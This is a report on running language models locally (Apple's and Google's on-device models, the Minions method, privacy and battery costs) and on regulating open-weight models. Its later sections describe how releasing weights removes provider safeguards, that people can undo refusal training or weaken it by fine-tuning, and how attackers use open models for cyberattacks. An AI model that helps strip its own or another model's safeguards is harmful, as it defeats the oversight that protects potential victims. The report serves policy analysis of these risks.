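Resale could help the card owner. Reselling a card for half its purchase price halves every break-even time in the table, and graphics card prices rose 35% in three months this autumn, according to TechSpot. But someone who buys during a shortage risks a large loss when the shortage ends.

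### Sharing one task between two models

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models, whereas a router gives the whole query to one. A small model on the user's machine reads a long document, and a frontier model in the cloud directs it without seeing the full text. Because providers charge for every token their models read, this removes most of the cloud bill.

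In the simpler version, called Minion, the two models just chat until the cloud model has enough information to answer. The small model often failed to follow instructions with several parts, and it got confused by long texts. The second version, MinionS, avoids both problems:

1. The cloud model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and creates a simple question for each one, such as a request for the total revenue in 2015.
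2. The user's machine runs the program, and the small model answers the questions in parallel. It declines to answer when a piece doesn't contain the information.
3. The cloud model receives only the useful answers. It then writes the final answer or starts another round.

Step 2 also gives a single user something to batch, since the small model can work on many pieces at once.

Narayan and colleagues tested both versions on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. They used GPT-4o as the cloud model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the local one.

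| Method | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama alone | 44.4% | $0 |
| Minion | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| MinionS | 70.9% | $0.042 |

MinionS kept 98% of GPT-4o's accuracy for 18% of the cost. With a local model of 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 66.2% and the cost rose to $0.052, because the findings the weaker model sent were less concise. These costs exclude the local machine and its electricity, which is reasonable only if the user already owns the computer. Narayan and colleagues didn't measure speed, but they calculate that under some conditions MinionS takes up to five times as long as the cloud model alone.

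MinionS saves fewer cents per question now than in early 2025 if the alternative is a cheap cloud model. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $0.233 covered about 93,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B can read that many in the cloud for $0.04 at Doubleword's price, the same amount MinionS spent on GPT-4o. MinionS is still worthwhile with an expensive frontier model. Knoop and Holtmann list Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens, so reading the same document costs $0.47, and a similar percentage saving would be worth about $0.38 per question.

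Ordinary document search is a simpler alternative when the answer is in one place. On the financial reports, GPT-4o gave better answers when it received the 50 or more passages that best matched the question's keywords than when it received the whole document. Search worked less well for summarising novels, where the relevant details are spread throughout the book. On that task, MinionS came close to the quality of GPT-4o given the whole book, while sending GPT-4o about 11,500 tokens per book instead of 108,000.

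## What local models change for developers and users

Someone who buys a graphics card to save on cloud fees will usually lose money, but an app developer can save money with local models because customers have already bought the phones and laptops that run them. Suppose an app has 100,000 users who each request five summaries a day, and each summary takes 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Doubleword charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the cloud bill would be about $115,000 a year. If the model runs on users' own devices, the developer pays nothing per summary and has no server to run.

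A local model works without an internet connection, but the developer has to make it fit on hardware that someone else chose. Apple and Google now build models into their operating systems and browsers, which removes some of this work but gives the developer less control.

### Shipping a model with an app

A developer who wants to use their own model first has to get users to download it. A model with 3 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, is about 1.6 GB and takes more than four minutes to download at 50 megabits per second. *Mobile AI is different* warns that few people will adopt an app whose model is too large.

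The model then has to fit in the roughly 2 GB that an app can reliably use on an 8 GB phone. That is enough for 3.7 billion parameters at 4 bits if nothing else needs memory. The KV cache and the rest of the app also need memory, so 3 billion is a more realistic limit.

Chips also differ from phone to phone, and even a single iPhone may run parts of a model on its main, graphics and neural processors. Apple's and Google's software therefore generates the final machine code on the phone. For a large model on Apple's neural processor, this can take more than a minute, in addition to the download time.

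A data-centre chip calculates a model's attention heads in parallel to save time, but engineers often make a phone calculate them one after another, so that fewer intermediate results take up memory at once. They quantise these results as well as the weights, and sometimes have to design a new model for phones and distil the original into it.

Few people do this work, according to the same account. Specialist engineers could easily cost more than an app's cloud bill of $115,000 a year, so shipping a custom model makes sense mainly for large apps or those that must work offline.

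### Apple's built-in models

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives apps access to the language model built into iOS and macOS. Apple built the current generation of models with Google. The standard on-device model, AFM 3 Core, is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. The most capable devices run AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time.

At 4 bits, 20 billion parameters take about 11 GB, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model selects new experts for every token. If each token required fetching a billion parameters from flash at 4 GB per second, the phone could generate only about 7 tokens per second. Apple's model selects its experts when it processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally as it generates the answer, so the user waits for experts to load from flash only a few times per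 answer.

An app can use the on-device model to write or summarise text, answer questions about an image, or fill in a fixed set of fields. The model can also call functions in the app, known as tools. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) introduces a tool that searches the user's data on the device, which helps because a small model stores few facts.

For harder requests, an app can use a larger model on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* compares the two options:

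| | On-device model | Cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Works offline | Yes | No |
| Usage limit | None | Daily limit for each user |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | Three levels |
| Context | 4,096 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |

Apple's on-device limit of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, covers the prompt and the answer together. The larger on-device model may accept more. An Apple employee wrote in the Apple forum thread *Use different model in foundation model* that a 4,096-token context means the model is the 3-billion-parameter one, and Apple's sample code shows a context of 8,192 tokens.

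The app's developer decides which requests go to the cloud. Apple recommends starting with the on-device model, testing the feature, and using the cloud only if the results aren't good enough. Switching takes one line of code. If the connection fails, the app can repeat the request on the device.

The cloud model is free, but Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* limits it to members of the company's small-business programme with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. A developer whose app passes that number has six months to move to an alternative. Developers who depend on the cloud model therefore lose it as their apps become popular, while the on-device model has no such limit.

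### Gemini Nano on Android

Gemini Nano is Google's equivalent for Android. Apps use it through AICore, a system service that downloads the model, updates it and runs it on whatever chip the phone has. All apps share one copy, which saves storage. If five apps each came with their own 1.6 GB model, the models would take up 8 GB.

Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* covers ready-made functions for summarising, proofreading and rewriting text, describing images and working with speech. Apps on supported devices can also send their own prompts and let the model call tools. The tasks have to be fairly short. InfoQ (2025) reported that when Google introduced the ready-made functions that year, the summarising function could handle documents of up to 3,000 English words.

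The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Google's open Gemma 4 models and comes in two sizes. The smaller, E2B, is three times as fast as E4B, which is better at complex tasks. Google says the new models run up to four times faster than previous versions and use up to 60% less battery, though typical gains are probably smaller.

An app can't use Gemini Nano as freely as its own model. Google limits how many requests each app can make in a short time and how much battery it can use over a longer period, such as a day. The app must also be on screen. A note-taking app can summarise a page while its user waits, but it can't work through 500 old notes overnight. Apple is less strict, but an Apple engineer wrote in Apple's *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that iOS may slow down or cancel an app's background requests.

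AICore doesn't send requests to the cloud, but developers can add a separate Google service, described in Google's *Gemini Nano*, that automatically sends them to a larger Gemini model if the phone doesn't support Nano.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Websites can also use Gemini Nano through desktop Chrome. The first request from a site makes Chrome download the model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser first runs a short test on the graphics processor, then picks a larger or smaller version of the model, for example one with 4 billion or 2 billion parameters.

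Many computers can't run the model built into Chrome. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) lists the requirements as 22 GB of free disk space, an unmetered connection, and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of main memory with at least four processor cores. Chrome on phones doesn't support the model at all. A website that uses it therefore still needs to run a model on a server for many of its visitors.

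Chrome also deletes the model when disk space runs low, even if a site is using it, and doesn't download it again until a site requests it. Each update requires downloading the whole model again.

Local model downloads have annoyed some users. Reports in 2026 pointed out that Chrome's local model could take up to 4 GB of storage without the browser clearly telling the user. Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and used it for security features such as scam detection, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

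### Built-in models change with updates

People often prefer local models because they don't want anyone else to change the model they use. An open-weight model that a developer ships with an app offers that protection, but a built-in model doesn't, even though it is also stored on the user's disk.

Apple has released three versions of its on-device model, with iOS 26.0, 26.4 and 27.0, according to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*. An app can't keep the old version when the user updates the phone. *Foundation Models updates* tells developers to retest their prompts with each new version and, if necessary, maintain separate prompts for each. Since people update at different times, an app may have to work with several versions at once.

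The model can also differ between phones running the same software. In Apple's *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro*, a developer reported that the same app called its tools differently on the two phones. An Apple employee confirmed that the hardware determines the model. The iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max run the 20-billion-parameter model in iOS 27.0, and older phones run a different one.

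Developers also can't rely on the model in a Google phone staying the same. In July 2026, Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* listed the Pixel 9 with the second version of Gemini Nano, but by November Google listed it with the third. Pixel 9 owners probably got better answers, but any developer who had tuned a prompt on that phone had to check it again.

A developer who needs the same behaviour every time can plug an open model into Apple's framework, but then has to deal with the download size and memory limits again.

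### Dictation and removing names

Small models do best on narrow tasks such as dictation, for which Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced uses only about 1 billion active parameters. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred its transcripts in 44.7% of comparisons and the old dictation system's in 17.6%, with no preference in the rest. The model also uses 1 billion active parameters to read text aloud, in a voice that listeners rated 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's current voice.

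These tests show that a built-in model can replace an older specialised one and do the job better. Apple ran them against its own older products, so they don't measure how the phone compares with a cloud transcription service.

Speed shouldn't be a problem for dictation. At 4 bits, a 1-billion-parameter model takes up 0.54 GB, so a phone that reads 77 GB per second from memory could generate up to about 140 tokens per second. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens per second. Even at half its maximum speed, the phone would generate text about 20 times faster than the user talks. Most of the delay the user notices will come from processing the sound and waiting for the end of a phrase.

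Older phones can still transcribe speech with simpler models. In July, Google offered a basic transcription mode on most devices with Android 12 or later. The advanced mode, which uses a generative model, was available only on the Pixel 10 series.

A local model could also remove personal data before an app sends a document to the cloud. Mastercard's small models did a similar job on card records, with a best F1 score of about 97%.

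Finding 97% of names would be a good score for a filter that sorts records, but it may not be enough for privacy. If a letter mentions 20 different people, the chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so nearly half of such letters would still contain at least one name. To remove every name from 95% of the letters, the filter would have to find about 99.7% of names. In practice, errors cluster, since a filter that misses one unusual name will probably miss similar ones. Doing the whole task locally is safer for very sensitive documents.

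### What stays on the device

When a built-in model handles a request, the text doesn't have to go to a server. Google designed AICore to keep each app's requests separate and not to store the input or the answer after processing. AICore has no direct internet access and downloads models through a separate, open-source component.

This protects the user from the model's provider but not from the app. The app can read both the prompt and the answer, and AICore doesn't stop it from uploading them. A user who wants to know whether a diary app is private has to check what the app does with the diary as well as where the model runs.

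Privacy is harder to judge in apps that use both local and cloud models. In a demonstration by Apple, a crafts app analyses the user's photos on the phone, then uses a cloud model to suggest projects. The cloud model receives the full history of the session, so information from the local step also leaves the phone. Apple advises developers to consider privacy when they combine models this way.

With Google's automatic fallback, privacy can depend on the phone. The same app feature may process a message locally on a new Pixel but send it to a data centre from an older phone. Users have no obvious way to tell which happens unless the developer explains it.

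Some cloud services expose user data less than others. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple, and the company lets independent researchers check this. The guarantee also covers Apple's most capable model, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Users have to trust more companies and more engineering than with a local model, but they need far less trust than with a service that keeps their chats.

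### Delay, offline use and battery

A local model starts working without a network delay, which is most noticeable with short answers. NineTwoThree's *WWDC 2026 and AI* (2026), a blog post from an app agency, puts the speed of Apple's 3-billion-parameter model at roughly 30 tokens per second on an iPhone 15 Pro. At that speed, a 15-token suggested reply takes half a second and a 300-token summary takes 10 seconds. A cloud service can easily be faster for the summary, even with the network delay.

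In July 2026 Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the AI processor in its Pixel phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the offline uses on the Pixel 10 include trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart-home controls. A small model is better suited to smart-home controls than to trip planning. It can turn "make the bedroom warmer" into a command using only the request and a list of devices. Planning a trip requires facts about places, which small models store poorly and which may be out of date, so an offline plan needs checking.

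In the Stanford and Together AI tests, a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro used about 350 joules per query. A phone battery holds roughly 14 watt-hours, or 50,000 joules, so each query takes about 0.7% of a charge. Ten queries a day would use only about 7%, but 140 would empty the battery. The answers were fairly long, taking 37 seconds each, and a one-line reply uses much less energy.

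According to a summary of a Google talk by AI Engineer (2026), Android's AICore attributes the battery used by a model request to the app that made it. Users might then judge an app by this battery use, much as they might judge it by how much it uses GPS.

### Who gets the features

Gemini Nano 4 supported only seven phones when Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, reported on it in August, all of them new Pixels or Samsung foldables. The number was the same in the November list. Counting the phones, tablets and laptops on that list that let apps send their own prompts gives:

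| Gemini Nano version | Supported devices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | Galaxy Z Fold7, Xiaomi 15 |
| 3 | 39 | Pixel 9 and 10, Galaxy S26 |
| 4 | 7 | Pixel 11, Galaxy Z Fold8 |

Most are expensive models, although a few, such as those from POCO, cost less.

Gemini Intelligence, Google's newest set of assistant features, requires a phone with at least 12 GB of memory, a flagship chip and version 3 or later of Gemini Nano, according to Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. In November Google extended the features to more devices, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, *Gemini Intelligence*, 2026).

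If manufacturers respond to the memory shortage by cutting some phones from 12 GB to 8 GB, as IDC expected, buyers of those phones will lose the whole set of features, even if the rest of the phone is as good as before.

Cloud models could make up for weak hardware, since they don't run in the phone's memory. Google's fallback service works this way if the developer pays for it. Except on the Apple Watch, Apple offers its cloud model only on devices that support Apple Intelligence, so owners of older iPhones can't use either the local or the cloud model.

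From software release 27.3, Apple is also giving people with a paid iCloud+ plan higher daily limits than other users on features that use server models, including features in other companies' apps, according to *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026). *Siri AI usage limits will depend on your iCloud+ plan* (Chawake, 2026) puts the highest allowance at 20 times the standard one. Simple requests, such as setting a timer, don't count towards the limits.

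Another advantage of local models is that once somebody owns a suitable phone, no company has a reason to limit how often they use a local model on it, except to protect the battery and keep the phone responsive.

### How many people use local models

Device lists show only who could run a local model, which is more people than actually run one. The gap is especially large with Chrome because it downloads Gemini Nano in the background. A person can have the model on their computer for years without knowing it or using it for anything except scam detection.

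Use of separately downloaded models is hard to count for a different reason. Pete Warden, who develops speech models that run on users' devices, told Lorica (2026) in *Why AI Wants to Be Local* that a company can't tell when people use a local model, because the model never contacts the company's servers. Download counts don't measure use either, because one person may download the same model ten times, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand laptops.

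Warden thinks most people have never heard of these models. He blames a lack of marketing more than the models' quality or the difficulty of using them, since large AI companies can sell subscriptions to a cloud service but earn little from a model that runs on the user's own device. He has an interest in promoting local AI, but his explanation fits the behavior of Apple and Google, which earn money from devices or advertising and give their local models away as part of a larger product.

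### Agents on phones and PCs

An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a calendar or a web browser and deciding what to do after each result. Apple and Google added support for agents in 2026. Google's software can automatically pass each tool's result back to Gemini Nano until the task is finished.

The small context limits how long such a task can be. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take 800 tokens, and each step adds 300 tokens for the call and its result. Apple's model, with its 4,096-token context, then has room for about 11 steps, while the cloud model has room for about 100. An app can summarise or delete earlier steps to make room for more, but this may remove information the agent needs later.

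Tool calls can also go wrong without causing an error. An Apple engineer says the framework guarantees that a tool call has the right structure, but it can't guarantee that the content is right. If the user asks for a meeting next Friday, the model may fill in a valid date for the wrong Friday. An app should therefore ask for confirmation before it sends a message, spends money or deletes anything.

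Apple seems to expect little from small models on difficult tasks, since it uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, for its most demanding work, such as agentic tool use and complex reasoning. The cloud models may also be improving faster. In Apple's comparisons with the previous generation, graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model in 45.6% of cases and the old one in 23.3%. For the main cloud model, they preferred the new version in 64.7% of cases and the old one in 8.7%.

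Battery life is another limit. Suppose a small model on a phone runs at 30 tokens per second and draws 9.5 watts. If it generated as many tokens per task as Qwen3.8-27B does on the Artificial Analysis index, one task would use about 70% of the battery.

Agents can do considerably more on a good PC. Qwen3.8-27B came fairly close to Claude Opus 4.6 on command-line tasks. But in the Stanford and Together AI tests, MiniMax-M2.5 failed most general-assistant tasks on both a server and a Mac, so faster hardware doesn't fix these failures.

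Local agents are best suited to jobs where a program can check the result and nobody is waiting for it, such as fixing code until its tests pass. A PC can work on these all night with no per-token fee, and a failed attempt wastes only time and electricity.

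## What local models change for regulation and misuse

An agent that runs on someone's own PC leaves no record with any AI company. Many users want that privacy, but it also means no company can step in if the user is running a scam. Most safeguards on commercial models depend on a provider that sits between the user and the model.

### Safeguards that need a provider's server

A company that keeps a model's weights private receives every request and sends every answer, so it can act at several points.

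| Safeguard | On the provider's server | On a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The provider can verify customers and ban them | Nobody needs an account |
| Monitoring | The provider looks for patterns of abuse | The developer sees no requests |
| Filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | The user decides whether to run one |
| Updates | The provider fixes a weakness for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to install the fix |
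| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Labels | The provider marks text or images as AI-made | The user can leave the marks out |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays with a downloaded model, but people who have the weights can often undo it. Refusals barely interfered with AISI's tests of recent open models.

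Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper, from the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, also warns that one skilled team can publish an altered model for people who couldn't have made it themselves.

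These problems come from open weights more than from local inference. Apple and Google keep control of the models built into their phones and can replace them with an update. But the developer of an open model can't see how people use it, whether it runs on a rented server or a laptop.

### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the standard argument that falling costs spread every ability. They write a model's performance as

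- performance = f(g(dollars spent on training)),

where g converts dollars into computing and f converts computing into performance. Better chips improve g and better methods improve f. This has two effects:

- **Access effect:** reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
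- **Performance effect:** the same budget buys a better model each year, including for the companies with the largest budgets.

The largest developers therefore reach each new ability first, and everyone else follows. Pilz and colleagues expect the same order for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software. They use the term "critical period" for the time between a developer discovering such an ability and malicious or careless users gaining it. Governments and companies can use this period to prepare.

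If costs fall at a steady rate, the wait for a smaller developer is

- years = ln(original cost ÷ smaller budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor by which the cost falls).

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If better methods cut the computing needed to match it by a factor of 3 each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year. A developer with $100,000 could then match GPT-4 after 4.8 years, or after 3.2 years if methods cut the computing needed sixfold a year.

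Home users get frontier abilities much sooner by downloading a model that somebody else paid to train than they would by training their own. Based on its study of gaming cards, Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that these abilities are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which complicates regulation. Its estimate is reasonable for benchmark scores but not for factual knowledge.

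No government can stop methods from improving everywhere, but only a few companies decide whether to publish strong models. If those companies all stopped publishing them, abilities would still spread, but probably over several years instead of less than one, and that difference matters for policy.

A large developer's lead also doesn't always help defenders. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful, so followers can catch up completely on those tasks. In biotechnology, an attacker with a weaker model may have the advantage, because a harmful agent can be easier to design than a cure.

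### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold, according to Pilz and colleagues. The table shows the compute a developer would need to match a 10²⁵-FLOP model from 2023 if the requirement falls threefold each year, and if it falls sixfold, the rate Epoch AI estimates from its capabilities index.

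| Year | Threefold saving | Sixfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

A developer in 2026 could therefore match the 2023 model with between 1/216 and 1/27 of the computing that triggers the presumption. Even 1/216 would take one RTX 5090 about seven years at the speed of the Puro-2B run, so the gap in coverage matters more for small companies than for people training at home.

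Most models small enough to run on a gaming card fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. By the FLOP rule, a dense model with 40 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach it. LG trained EXAONE 4.0 32B with roughly a quarter of that compute, and the model matched OpenAI's o1's scores on three measures.

Distillation adds little to a model's compute total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pre-training. But generating DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 took only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP if they averaged 10,000 tokens each. The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher presumably doesn't count towards the student's total.

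*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a trade-off in lowering a regulatory compute threshold as training methods improve. Lowering it would keep it at the same level of ability, but would also impose duties meant for the largest companies on many small ones. By 2026, a threshold of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would cover an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold may not need to fall as fast as methods improve, because society may have adapted to older abilities by then.

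Some have proposed raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, would still exceed it. The Act allows updates but has no formula for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the amount of computing that developers report.

The right compute threshold depends on the rule's purpose. A high threshold can make the largest developers test for new dangers, which they usually encounter first. It doesn't cover smaller models that later gain the same abilities at lower cost. Regulators would have to test what those models can do, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In both cases, the duties apply to the developer, not to someone who only runs the model at home.

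### Attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Attackers combine software made for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who illicitly resell access to hosted models).

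The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The attackers' software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person, and it costs little to run at scale. It is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect for now.

This is good evidence that cheap models help attackers, but weaker evidence about local inference. Some of the attackers used hosted models, and the NCSC doesn't report where the others ran theirs. Attackers have little financial reason to use a home machine. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a simulated company network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's own prices, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

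The best open models can now do some work that recently required a closed one. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update. Software companies therefore have less time to deliver a fix after publishing it.

A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reached a more alarming conclusion. It cites an American AI developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) built complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The finding comes from a competitor and concerns one skill, but a five-month lag is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months for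 cyber skills in general.

The committees also point to a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source testing tool with a DeepSeek model.

### Chinese models in American companies

The House report, by the Republican chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, is mainly about legitimate businesses. It examines why American companies use Chinese open-weight models and finds that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

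IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from two of the companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use the models.

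The chairmen accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They worry more about flaws that ordinary tests may miss and about depending on the models. Developers can change the licence terms for future versions. DoorDash estimates that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, though it could replace most of the others more easily.

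A company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without saying where it came from, which makes the model harder to trace than foreign network equipment.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, lists the main ones:

- build competitive American open-weight models;
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
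- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

By September 2026, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*.

These measures would address dependence more than misuse. Good American open models would give companies an alternative, but criminals could download them too. A list of the models in a company's products also wouldn't cover someone who downloads a model for personal use.

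### The case for open and local models

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Tse and colleagues note that a security team can run an open model on its own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few providers. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research because that work requires looking inside a model.

AI is already helping defenders find flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

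Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally, though. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, while a defender's agent might shut down a working hospital system by mistake. One of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term.

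Besides protecting privacy, local models let people adapt AI to languages that large providers neglect. They also make it harder for a few firms to decide who may use AI and on what terms.

The models that cause most concern, such as GLM-5.2, need more memory than ordinary home hardware has. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI has an interest in that conclusion, but the memory requirement is real. Still, it does little to stop criminals who can rent a server, and it will matter less as smaller models improve.

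A model's small size is less reassuring when the risk is biological. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120B before releasing it in August 2025, and that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. A quantised copy fits on a 128 GB Mac. The test score doesn't show that somebody could carry out the work in a laboratory.

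Other leading open models did about as well on that test, so the release may have added little danger. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

### Which responses reach a home machine

**Testing before release** is a developer's last chance to decide to keep a model private. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should test what a skilled team could get an open model to do after modifying it, and set stricter limits than for a closed model. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners, then through its own servers, and finally as a download. This gave defenders some notice, but the weights still became public. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows how capable the model was.

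Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training can make a model safer even on a private PC, because the model never learns the material. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such models resisted later attempts to teach them the material much better than models corrected after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model a document that contains the missing information. Filtering is also probably less useful against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skills as finding one to fix.

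**Using the lag to prepare** works wherever the attacker's model runs. Large developers can tell governments about a dangerous ability when they find it, and give defenders early access to the model. AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag for cyber skills is the right one for planning, since attackers can rent servers and don't have to wait for a version that fits on a gaming card. A few months may be enough to fix a major browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals and factories.

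**Controls on data-centre chips** hardly affect consumer devices. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s or 600,000 RTX 4090s at 16-bit precision, while a home user needs only one card to run a model. Such controls can affect who trains the next frontier model and how many copies of a model someone can run at once. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities, which could catch attackers who rent servers but not those who use their own PCs.

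Governments can also restrict access to other things an attacker needs besides a model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, a model on a laptop or a textbook.
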